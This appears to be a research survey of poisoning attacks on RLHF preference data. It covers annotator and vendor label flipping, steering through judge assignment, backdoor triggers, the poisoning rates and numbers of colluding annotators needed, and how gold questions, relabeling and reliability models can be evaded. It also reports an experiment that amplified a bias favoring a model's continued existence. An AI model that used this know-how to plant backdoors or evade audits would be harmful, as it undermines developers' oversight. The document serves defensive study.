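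| Second split | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 | 73–84 |
| Base | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 | 77–80 |
| Larger | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 | 252–284 |

Choosing the judges thus had the same effect on the labels as falsifying roughly a fifth to a third of them, even though the person choosing does not alter any labels.

The effect on the trained model was much less predictable. The first two designs are splits of the same dataset and needed similar numbers of equivalent false labels, but one shifted the model by 63 points and the other by 5. In the second split, the model trained on a neutral assignment flagged nothing, so scores may have risen without often crossing the threshold for "unsafe".

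In the larger design, the interval includes zero, and an earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments gave a change of −5.5 points. Models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed with each other on 13% of the items. Chance differences in who judged which examples could therefore matter as much as deliberate steering. The 63-point result is real, but treating it as typical would be a mistake.

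A second dataset, in which 48 people rated how hazardous the situations in road videos looked, gives steadier evidence for the mechanism. Steering raised a model's scores by 3.6 points or lowered them by 3.5 on a 100-point scale, a gap of 7.0 points between the two directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's history so that it no longer showed which kinds of video that person found hazardous.

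Liu and colleagues also tested a partial remedy in which a rule that ignores past judgments sets half the assignments and the vendor chooses only the rest. On the road videos, this cut the gap from 7.0 points to 2.8 for one model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another, with everyone doing the same amount of work. On text, they instead tried quotas that required each person to judge a set number of items of each kind. This didn't reduce the steering, although similar quotas had helped with the videos.

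A developer could go further and randomly assign every item to annotators itself. This would stop the vendor from using assignments to steer the labels, but also from sending medical questions to doctors.

People in both datasets rated single items instead of comparing two answers, and the trained models only gave scores. Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical proof for comparisons. In its smallest case, 27 people each rank three options, and on every pair of options, 15 people agree with a certain ranking and 12 disagree. Each person judges one pair, so each pair gets nine judgments. A collector who knows all the rankings can choose the nine judges for each pair so that they agree with that ranking by 7 to 2 or oppose it by 6 to 3, independently of the other pairs. The collector could even make A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, with everybody answering honestly.

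A real vendor wouldn't know everyone's opinions in advance, and the proof uses a group built for the purpose. But that group is close to evenly divided on every pair, and near-even splits are common in preference data. Signing each label when the annotator enters it would not help against this kind of steering, because every label is genuine.

### Bias that comes with better writing

Honest annotators can also unintentionally reward a bias if the biased answers are better written. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor answers didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for the annotators, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison.

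When GPT-4.1 judged the answers, only the preferred one contained "AI" in 41% of comparisons, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. With human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it preferred the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when two answers had similar content.

A label records only which answer won. The reward model trained on these labels scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of closely matched pairs, although the judge preferred the answer without it. After PPO or DPO, nearly every answer contained the word, up from 19%.

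Hahm and colleagues present this as a way for a model to influence its own training, and say whether it happens naturally is an open question. They add that an attacker could cause it by manipulating training data. A vendor that writes both answers could do so by putting more care into the ones that carry the bias, and its annotators could still label every comparison correctly. When the researchers mixed such comparisons into ordinary preference data, a 5% share was enough to make the reward model favor the bias.

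The main experiments used the phrase "can you" as a trigger, but the effect didn't depend on it. Without a trigger, 45% of single answers contained "AI", and 97% did when the reward model picked the best of 16. The effect did require the biased answers to be better than the others. When they were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 still raised the bias from 11% to 33%, but when they were no better, the bias didn't rise.

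Much of the near-total shift under PPO and DPO also came from the starting model, which already associated the word "AI" with good writing. When Hahm and colleagues used the same biased comparisons to train models without that association, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% for Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. These smaller increases better indicate what a vendor could achieve through comparisons alone.

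Collecting fresh comparisons from the trained model did not quickly undo the bias. By then both answers usually contained "AI", so a label could no longer count against it. In the fifth round of training, the bias grew much more slowly, but the quality of the answers also improved much more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns limited the bias to 59% and 67%, but also lost much of the improvement in quality.

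### Whether any model's values changed

Hahm and colleagues also tested nine biases that matter more than a stray word, including sexism, militarism, promotion of Nike, and statements favoring the model's continued existence. All nine became more common. This appears to be the clearest case of preference labels changing a model's values.

But these nine tests used best-of-N only to choose among finished answers, without training the chatbot on the winners. The chatbot had already learned the bias from its fine-tuning data, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring of up to 16 of its answers. The preference labels therefore only made a sexist answer more likely to reach the user. The experiments used PPO and DPO only for the word "AI".

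Pathmanathan and colleagues' untriggered attack on harmlessness is stronger evidence that label flips alone can damage a value, but it had to flip 25% of the labels. Entezami and Naseh's attack on hate speech also flipped a fairly large share, at least 6% of a small dataset. The attacks that succeeded with 0.3% to 5% changed length, brand mentions or the score of a chosen answer, and honest annotators had expressed weak or no preferences about these.

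The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measured different things, but it fits the theory that an attacker has to outvote honest annotators wherever they largely agree. A model's values may therefore be most at risk on questions that divide honest people, such as political ones, where a small number of false labels could change which answer most labels favor. A good test would poison only the labels on a few such questions, train a clean model on them, and then ask it to write about related questions that the poisoned comparisons didn't cover.

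## From poisoning rates to numbers of annotators

In the experiments so far, successful attacks poisoned from 0.3% to 25% of the comparisons. Whether one dishonest annotator could poison enough comparisons depends on the poisoning rate the attack needs and on how many labels each annotator contributes.

The table collects the main results. Only a few studies tried several rates to find where the attack began to work, so most of these results aren't true thresholds. Many counts are approximate.

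| Study | Training | Attacker controlled | Dataset size | Rate | Count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model | Prompts, labels, demonstrations | 42,537 | 0.5% | 212 | Trigger cuts accuracy to 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Prompts, labels, demonstrations | 42,537 | 5% | 2,127 | Jailbreak backdoor |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | PPO | Prompts, labels | 42,500 | 5% | 2,127 | Failed |
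| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | PPO | The same, plus 22 demonstrations | 42,500 | 5% | 2,127 | Backdoor in Llama-3 8B |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | DPO | Prompts, labels | 42,500 | 2% | 851 | 100% success |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | DPO | The same, plus 22 demonstrations | 42,500 | 1% | 425 | 100% success |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, random choice | Prompts, labels | 42,537 | 4% | 1,701 | Clear backdoor |
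| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, selected | Prompts, labels | 42,537 | 0.5% | 212 | Weaker backdoor |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, selected, no trigger | Labels | 42,537 | 25% | 10,634 | Same harm as 50% random flips |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Prompts, answers | 160,800 | 3% | 4,800 | Name appears 0.7 to 82 points more often |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Prompts, labels | 62,000 | 5% | 3,100 | Quality falls 13 to 33 points |
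| Wu and colleagues (2026) | DPO | Whole comparisons | Not stated | 10% | Not stated | 30% and 7% success |
| *RLHFPoison* | PPO | Labels | 330,000 | 5% | 16,500 | Answers 36% longer |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) | Reward model | Labels | Up to 330,000 | 0.3% | Up to 1,000 | One chosen answer wins |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Best-of-N | Answers, labels, demonstrations | 349,000 | 1% | 3,500 | Near-constant praise for four of six targets |
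| Entezami and Naseh | PPO | Labels on one subject | 6,192 | 6% | 390 | Lower safety scores |
| Hilel and colleagues | KTO | Votes on own chats | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | False claim favored 51% of the time |

### Why the figures differ

The reported poisoning rates differ partly because the studies measured different things, and corrupting a reward model takes far less poisoned data than corrupting the chatbot trained with it.

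Training settings also matter. With random poison, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* produced a complete backdoor at 2% after one pass of DPO, while Pathmanathan and colleagues needed about 4% and several passes. One likely reason is that the first study updated all the model's weights, while the second used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The models and measures of success also differed. Wu and colleagues also used LoRA and a single pass, which may have contributed to their weak results at 10%.

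Extra training passes can partly make up for a low poisoning rate. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, with 4% of the data poisoned at random, the trigger's effect on a harmfulness score grew from 0.41 after two passes to 3.02 after five. When the poisoned 4% was selected rather than random, the effect was already 5.42 after two passes and hardly changed after that.

An attack with a narrow goal usually needs less poisoned data. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, a 1% poisoning rate lowered the reward model's accuracy to 36.3%, slightly below the 38.2% they got by poisoning 3% at random. At 0.5%, though, the narrow attack was less effective than the random one.

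Careful selection helps most when the attacker can see inside a model. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels used to train small reward models. Random flips changed little, but flips chosen using internal features that respond to safety substantially damaged the reward models' safety judgments while leaving their judgments of ordinary chat intact. This suggests that a well-informed attacker could damage a safety value with far fewer than 25% of the labels. But the damage to reward models might not carry over to a chatbot.

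Poison in another training stage can matter more than any of these, as the two rows with 22 extra demonstrations show.

### Whether the rate or the count matters

If a developer doubles its honest data, an attacker may not have to double the poison. The best evidence for this comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns language from a huge body of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

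One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Supervised fine-tuning gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. A jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the same pattern. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted the formula

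success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. To keep success at 80% when the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attacker needs only about 17% more poison. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas might fit equally well.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, made a much bigger difference. Cutting it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

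Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, offer a way to see when the rate should matter instead. They study how poison lowers a model's general quality, with no trigger involved. In the simplest case, for a model with a single adjustable number, poison at rate ε moves that number by about

ε × g / h

where g is the pull of the poisoned data and h is how firmly the clean data hold the number in place. The number of poisoned examples doesn't appear. In this case the loss of quality grows with the square of ε, so halving the rate cuts the damage to a quarter. Their real pretraining runs followed a power law with a different exponent, which makes the simple case only a rough guide.

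The derivation only works if h is above zero. For a secret word that the clean data never contain, h is close to zero and the formula no longer holds. The effect then depends on how many poisoned examples there are and how far each one shifts the model. Halder and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about triggers, but it would explain why the count and the learning rate mattered so much in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

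The effect of an attack without a trigger may also depend on the poisoning rate rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to favor Catholicism and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

A secret trigger in harmlessness comparisons is a less clear case than either, because honest training to refuse harmful requests probably works against the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' jailbreak experiments largely avoided this conflict by keeping the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples and enlarging the datasets with harmless instructions.

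Other results in the same paper suggest that the kind of clean data matters a lot. It took further training on about 100,000 harmless examples to bring the jailbreak backdoor in Llama close to zero, but only 100 German questions with English answers to push the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. The models and behaviors differ, so the thousandfold gap is only suggestive, but preference data for safety looks more like the German questions than the harmless examples.

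The direct evidence from preference training is mixed:

- Rando and Tramèr's comparison of one and two passes of PPO, described earlier, favors the rate. But all their poisoning runs drew on the same honest comparisons, so they never tested what happens when the honest data grow.
- Baumgärtner and colleagues had more success with 2,000 poisoned comparisons at a rate of 4.6% than with 3,500 at 1%. This also favors the rate, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.
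- Hilel and colleagues' results favor the count, but only where the honest votes are about other subjects.

Nobody seems to have settled the question for preference data at a large scale. Souly and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies of poisoned post-training, including Rando and Tramèr's and PoisonBench, had not examined how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. A good test would hold the number of poisoned comparisons at about 850 and add honest ones, drawn from safety conversations in one version and from unrelated subjects in another.

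### How many people it takes

The best-known figures on who labels preference data are several years old. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors. In Bai and colleagues' data from the same year, a few workers supplied most of the comparisons. Some of OpenAI's projects now involve more than 10,000 contractors. These headcounts don't show how many preference labels each person contributes, so we can only work through examples.

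The table shows how many dishonest annotators it takes to reach a given poisoning rate. It assumes that every annotator labels the same number of comparisons and that dishonest annotators can falsify as many of their own labels as they like.

| Annotators | Share of labels each | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 20 | 50 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 50 | 200 | 500 | 2,500 |

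In a team of 40, one person could poison 0.5% of the dataset by falsifying a fifth of their own labels. Reaching 2% would mean falsifying four fifths of them, which is harder to hide.

These numbers assume that an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, not the number of poisoned comparisons. Suppose 1,000 people each label 1,000 comparisons, for a dataset of one million. If an attack on DPO needs 2% of the data, it takes 20,000 false labels and 20 people. If it needs only the 851 comparisons that made up 2% in the experiment, one person can supply them all. Researchers haven't settled whether the rate or the count matters, so a developer with a large dataset can't tell whether an attack would take many colluding annotators or just one.

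The labor is modest either way. If each comparison takes five minutes, the 2,127 in Rando and Tramèr's successful attack would take one person about 177 hours, or about six weeks at the 29 paid hours a week that was typical in the survey of US data workers.

Annotators in real workforces rarely supply equal numbers of labels, and a large headcount is weak protection if a few people do most of the work. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 annotators supply 80% of the labels. Each of those 20 supplies 4%, so one could pass the 2% mark alone and two could pass 5%. The other 980 supply about 0.02% each, so 25 of them would have to cooperate to reach even 0.5%.

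An annotator can also become one of the prolific few, especially by working carelessly. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project that paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label the political stance of Reddit posts. Agreement was unexpectedly low in the first two batches of 1,000 posts, and the researchers traced this to several prolific workers who had not read what they were labeling. These workers wanted money and weren't labeling preferences, but they still contributed many labels despite their carelessness.

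Specialist work concentrates labels among even fewer annotators. If ten doctors split the medical comparisons evenly, each supplies 10% of the medical labels, however many people label everything else. For an attacker who wants to change what the model says about one drug, the relevant poisoning rate is the share of medical labels they control.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The table of annotator numbers assumes that nobody detects the false labels or removes the people who enter them. It also assumes that accomplices don't need to agree on which items to falsify, because the platform assigns items at random and any item is suitable. For a backdoor, they still have to agree on one trigger.

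A more doubtful assumption is that annotators can do what the attackers in the experiments did. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can change labels and nothing else. Pathmanathan and colleagues call universal backdoors less practical because the annotator must be able to put the trigger in the prompt. If a vendor doesn't let annotators write prompts, the low figures for jailbreak triggers don't apply. The 25% figure for untriggered damage to safety is closer to this situation, and it corresponds to ten annotators out of 40 or 250 out of 1,000. Even that figure assumes an attacker who can pick the best labels to poison from the whole dataset.

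The arithmetic also assumes one label per comparison. If three randomly chosen annotators label each comparison and the majority wins, a dishonest annotator needs a second vote to poison it. If only other dishonest annotators supply that vote, then among 1,000 annotators it would take about 42 dishonest people instead of five to poison 0.5% of the comparisons, and about 136 instead of 50 to poison 5%. The true numbers would be lower, because honest annotators will sometimes supply the second vote by mistake.

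Someone who can alter the delivered file needs no accomplices, however many annotators there are and even if a majority vote decides each label. They can choose the comparisons most useful to the attack, and the false labels will appear under the names of honest annotators. Splitting the work between vendors helps only somewhat. If a developer buys a quarter of its labels from each of four vendors, an intruder at one of them has to change 2% of that vendor's labels to poison 0.5% of the whole dataset, and 20% to poison 5%.

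## Auditing annotators and what the tests can catch

The head counts above don't account for label checks. Vendors check labels mostly to find people who click at random, but the same checks might catch someone who falsifies labels on purpose. That depends largely on whether the attacker knows how the checks work.

### Gold questions

The vendor hides gold questions, which are comparisons with a known right answer, among an annotator's ordinary items. It counts how many each person gets wrong and retrains or removes those who miss too many.

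In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for golden questions in preference data. The correct answer must be nearly certain, because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question is poor evidence of carelessness. The question must also look like the rest, or annotators will recognize it and take care only there. They suggest using an existing reward model to select the pairs with the highest confidence scores. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's preference matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. Experts could then remove the remaining doubtful pairs.

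They tested this on 90 people from Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. For comparison, some tasks contained undisguised checks such as "Please select the first option". With both kinds of check, people who missed at least one did worse on the other comparisons than people who missed none, but the difference was larger for the disguised questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred disguised questions, and warn that too small a set leaves the check open to attack.

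Suppose honest annotators get 95% of gold questions right. On 50 questions they miss 2.5 on average, while someone who clicks at random misses 25. An annotator who falsifies a random 5% of their labels misses about 4.8. That is only 1.5 standard deviations above the honest average, so even this untargeted attacker would often pass.

An attacker who mislabels only prompts containing a secret word misses 2.5 gold questions on average, the same as an honest annotator. Adding more gold questions doesn't help, because none of them contains the word, and the developer would have to guess it to write one that does. An attacker who flips labels only on close calls is equally hard to catch this way, because the vendor has excluded close calls from the gold set.

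Gold questions also work poorly when annotators write the prompts, as they did for Bai and colleagues, because a gold question with someone else's prompt would stand out. The developer could instead respond to the annotator's own prompt with one plainly good and one plainly bad answer. If 2% of an attacker's 200 triggered prompts received such a pair, the attacker would unknowingly face about four tests. An honest annotator with a 5% error rate would almost never get all four wrong. However, an attacker who recognized the planted pairs could answer them honestly.

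### Relabeling by a second person

The vendor can also give some comparisons to a second person and count how often the two labels match. This agreement rate needs a correction for luck, since two people who choose at random between two answers match half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common score, makes that correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Bai and colleagues' 63% becomes (0.63 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

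An agreement score for the whole dataset is nearly useless for detecting one attacker. If one of 1,000 annotators reversed all of their labels, average agreement would fall from 63% to about 62.95%. The vendor has to compare individual annotators, but honest annotators also disagree often, which makes an attacker harder to identify.

If a vendor relabels 5% of all comparisons, a second annotator will see about ten of the 200 that an attacker has poisoned. If honest annotators agree 63% of the time, an honest annotator would disagree with the second one on about 3.7 of those ten, while an attacker who always reverses the honest choice would disagree on about 6.3. The standard deviation is about 1.5, so the two expected counts are only 1.7 standard deviations apart.

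Any cutoff either misses many attackers or accuses many honest people. The table applies three cutoffs to ten relabeled comparisons.

| Disagreements needed for an investigation | Chance of catching the attacker | Chance of flagging an honest annotator | Honest people flagged out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 71% | 12% | 60 |
| 7 or more | 46% | 3.6% | 18 |
| 8 or more | 22% | 0.7% | 4 |

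This version of the test is generous because it assumes the vendor looks only at the ten poisoned comparisons, and a real vendor doesn't know which those are. If the attacker labeled 1,000 comparisons, the second person sees about 50 of them, 40 of which have honest labels. The second person would disagree with the attacker on about 21 of the 50 and with an honest annotator on 18.5, a gap of less than one standard deviation. Relabeling all 1,000 would widen the gap to about 3.4 standard deviations, but the vendor would have to pay for every label twice.

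The result depends on how often honest annotators agree. At 75% agreement, the attacker would disagree on an average of 7.5 of the ten poisoned comparisons and an honest annotator on 2.5, a gap of more than three and a half standard deviations. On clear-cut safety questions, where agreement might reach 95%, relabeling even a few items would expose an annotator who reverses them. Vendors would therefore do better to relabel the clearest comparisons than a random sample. PoisonBench's second attack would escape this too, since it flips pairs of nearly equal overall quality.

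Whatever the count, a second person who reads the prompts may still notice a repeated trigger such as "SUDO".

### When there is no right answer

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to judge annotators when honest people disagree. The finished model is little help in judging any one annotator, because training mixes that person's labels with everyone else's.

They model an annotator who considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. An expert then labels a sample of the same comparisons, and the two agree with probability

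(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how strongly careful people and the expert lean the same way. If c is small, careful and careless annotators look much alike. A c of 0.26 gives 63% agreement for an annotator who is always careful and 60.4% for one who is careful 80% of the time. In 100 checked labels, that is 37 disagreements against about 40.

*How Humans Help LLMs* calculates the lowest error rate that any test could achieve on four preference datasets, to see how many labels an expert would need to inspect. On three of them, the test needed 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth had mostly clear preferences and needed far fewer. These figures are optimistic because the test uses the share of all people who would prefer each answer, which no expert knows. For an annotator who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check would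 mean inspecting a few hundred of them, and a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling instead.

The paper's alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and count how often they contradict themselves. People may disagree with an expert for good reasons, but a careful person should usually agree with their own earlier choice. If a careful annotator's two labels match 99% of the time, 100 repeated comparisons would produce about one contradiction, compared with 11 for someone who is careful 80% of the time. This separates the two annotators far better than comparing their labels with an expert's did.

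However, the 99% is an assumption, and the results come from theory and calculations on existing datasets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form preferences on the spot, especially about values, and that their inconsistency is biased in particular directions. If so, careful annotators will contradict themselves fairly often on the questions that matter most for safety.

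Self-consistency is also the easiest of these tests for an attacker to pass, because someone who always prefers the harmful answer after a secret word never contradicts themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that annotators make random errors because they are tired, lack expertise or want to save effort, and it explicitly does not assume bad intentions. A person who lies by a fixed rule would therefore look like an excellent worker.

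Removing inconsistent annotators can change the dataset more than a small attack would. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. A dishonest vendor could choose a cutoff that removes the annotators whose labels it wants to exclude, and present the removal as quality control.

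### Estimating who is reliable

If several people label each comparison, a statistical model can estimate both the right answers and each person's reliability. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right answers, usually the majority vote, and measures how often each annotator matches that guess. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

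Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers answer A and the other two prefer B. With no other evidence, the odds are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 for A against 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 for B, or 0.144 to 0.036. The model gives A an 80% chance of being the better answer, although a majority chose B.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to preference data. Its model allows for ties and estimates a table of probabilities for each annotator, such as how often that person calls a tie when A is really better. An annotator's reliability score is their average chance of judging correctly across the three possible outcomes. The method drops comparisons it classifies as ties and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable annotators agree.

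They applied it to helpfulness ratings in two public datasets. In MultiPref, with 227 annotators and 10,461 comparisons, the scores averaged 0.65 and mostly fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Some were below 0.4, mainly because those annotators had labeled too little for a stable estimate, so a vendor that removed the lowest scorers would remove many newcomers. The method also raised the share of comparisons counted as ties from 12% to 29%, which suggests that simple averaging had been picking a winner in many comparisons that were too close to call.

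After training on the cleaned data, the win rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO rose from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The experiments covered ordinary disagreement, not deliberate falsification.

An annotator who reversed every label wouldn't do much damage under this kind of model, because it would learn to treat their votes for A as good evidence for B. Someone who reverses only selected labels is harder to handle, because the model assumes that a person's error rate is the same on every comparison with the same true answer. If two honest annotators agree 63% of the time and their errors are independent, each is right about 75% of the time. An equally able annotator who reversed 200 of 1,000 labels would be right about 65% of the time, which is low but not unusual. Reversing 200 of 4,000 would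 lower their accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Worse, a good score gives the attacker more influence. In the example above, the 90% annotator could have earned that score on thousands of ordinary comparisons and then lied on this one. The model would accept the false label, though a plain majority vote would have rejected it.

Several accomplices could corrupt the reliability estimates by labeling many of the same comparisons and always agreeing with each other. The model may then score them as reliable and the honest annotators as careless.

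### Paying people to be careful

Vendors can use the test results to set pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a bonus for passing a test with pay that rises in proportion to the share of checked labels that pass. It measures how far each falls short of an ideal in which the company could see exactly how careful everyone was. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and to 25% under proportional pay.

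A bonus does worse because annotators aim for the cutoff. As the number of checks grows, they can predict more precisely how much effort they need to pass, and a self-interested annotator will do little more than that. An attacker could use the same knowledge to work out how many labels they can safely falsify.

Either scheme might reduce the random errors that make deliberate ones hard to see, but it gives an attacker little reason to stop. An attacker with an outside motive can accept lower pay, and one who passes the checks still collects the bonus.

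### Making lies unprofitable

Another approach is to try to remove the advantage of lying. A training method is strategyproof if annotators can never get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

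One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, adds up cautious estimates of everyone's rewards. Suppose answer A is half detail and half warmth, and answer B scores three quarters for detail and nothing for warmth. Ann values only detail and Ben values only warmth. A is worth 0.5 to each of them, for a total of 1, and B is worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben. The method correctly picks A. But if Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's apparent value to her drops to zero and its total to 0.5. B, the answer Ann prefers, then wins with 0.75.

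The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, compares answers by their lowest score from any person and picks the answer whose lowest score is highest. Suppose Ben now gives detail and warmth half weight each. A is worth 0.5 to both people, while B is worth 0.75 to Ann and 0.375 to Ben, so A wins. Ann's lie works again because it makes A look worthless to her, which drops A's lowest score to 0, below B's 0.375.

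Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single annotator who lies can make the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. The annotator claims to care enormously about a feature that nobody really values but that appears alongside the answer they want.

A strategyproof training method would remove every annotator's incentive to lie, but without further assumptions, any such method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable total welfare, where k is the number of annotators. With 100 annotators, that is 1%. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that when at least three options can win, only a dictatorship makes lying useless for every voter. The dictator's favorite may be worthless to the other 99 people, even if another option would have made all 100 nearly as happy as the favorite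 makes the dictator.

The paper's own method aims only to make lies nearly useless. It estimates a separate linear reward model for each annotator and takes the median weight on each feature, after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If five people's weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the last person can claim 1,000 and the median is still 3. The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the chatbot can raise or lower each feature independently. That assumption would fail if, for example, making an answer more detailed always made it less warm.

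The method costs quality in two ways. A median ignores how strongly people feel. If three people slightly like a feature, with weights of 0.1, and two strongly dislike it, with weights of −1, the median is positive although the average is −0.34. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the possible answers, its loss of quality is at most

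√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each annotator labels. More annotators shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To keep the second term constant when the number of annotators doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons, so the total grows eightfold. Even when all annotators have the same preferences, the extra factor of k remains in this bound.

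The theorems cover linear rewards, and the paper leaves nonlinear ones for future work. They also concern a different kind of adversary, one who exaggerates to sway the result. Strategyproofness removes the reason to exaggerate, but a person who sincerely wants a harmful chatbot can report that preference truthfully. The median still helps, because one extreme report can't move it far when most people hold similar views.

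A secret trigger word breaks the guarantee, which depends on each annotator's data covering every feature. Honest annotators never see the word, so their data can't determine what weight they would give it. If the developer treated those missing weights as zero, a plain median would also be zero and ignore the attacker's weight. This fix seems worth testing on a real reward model, where the word won't be a separate feature.

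### Limiting what one person can do

Since tests of individual annotators are weak, it may be better to organize the work so that one dishonest person can do little harm. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Measure | Attacker it hinders most | Attacker it doesn't stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person writes the prompt, another labels it | Annotator planting a secret trigger | Anyone who can edit the file | Proposed by Rando and Tramèr, who didn't test it |
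| Random assignment | Accomplices, or a manager who steers items | Annotator who lies on whatever arrives | A partly random version reduced steering in *Feedback Gerrymandering* |
| Cap on each person's labels | Prolific annotator | Owner of many accounts | Indirect, from experiments that varied the amount of poison |
| Two vendors label some of the same items | Manager or intruder at one vendor | Annotator with a few scattered lies | Indirect, from differences between HelpSteer3's vendors |
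| Records of who labeled what | Annotator, after something looks wrong | Intruder who edits under honest names | Helped trace careless workers in *Brexit Means Brexit* |

Having different people write and label the prompts seems to work best against a secret trigger. If an attacker writes 200 triggered prompts and 1,000 people share the labeling at random, 199 or 200 of the prompts will probably go to someone else. Accomplices would have to do about half the labeling to outvote the honest labels on those prompts. Separating the tasks does nothing against an annotator who only flips labels to cause a general shift. It also slows the work, because the second person has to read a conversation they didn't write. Rando and Tramèr note that Bai and colleagues had good results with one annotator per prompt and didn't explore the idea.

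Random assignment matters most when several people label each comparison. With ten accomplices among 1,000 annotators and three labels per comparison, about 30 in every 100,000 comparisons would go to two or more accomplices. If the accomplices could choose their comparisons, they could outvote the honest annotator every time. As with steering, random assignment protects against a dishonest manager only if the developer assigns the comparisons itself.

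A cap on labels per annotator should be set as a number and not only as a percentage, because a tiny share of a large dataset may be enough for a backdoor. In a dataset of one million comparisons, a cap of 200 labels per person would force an attacker who needs 851 poisoned labels to find at least four accomplices, but the developer would need 5,000 annotators. The cap would also depend on the vendor's identity checks, because one person with five accounts could get around it.

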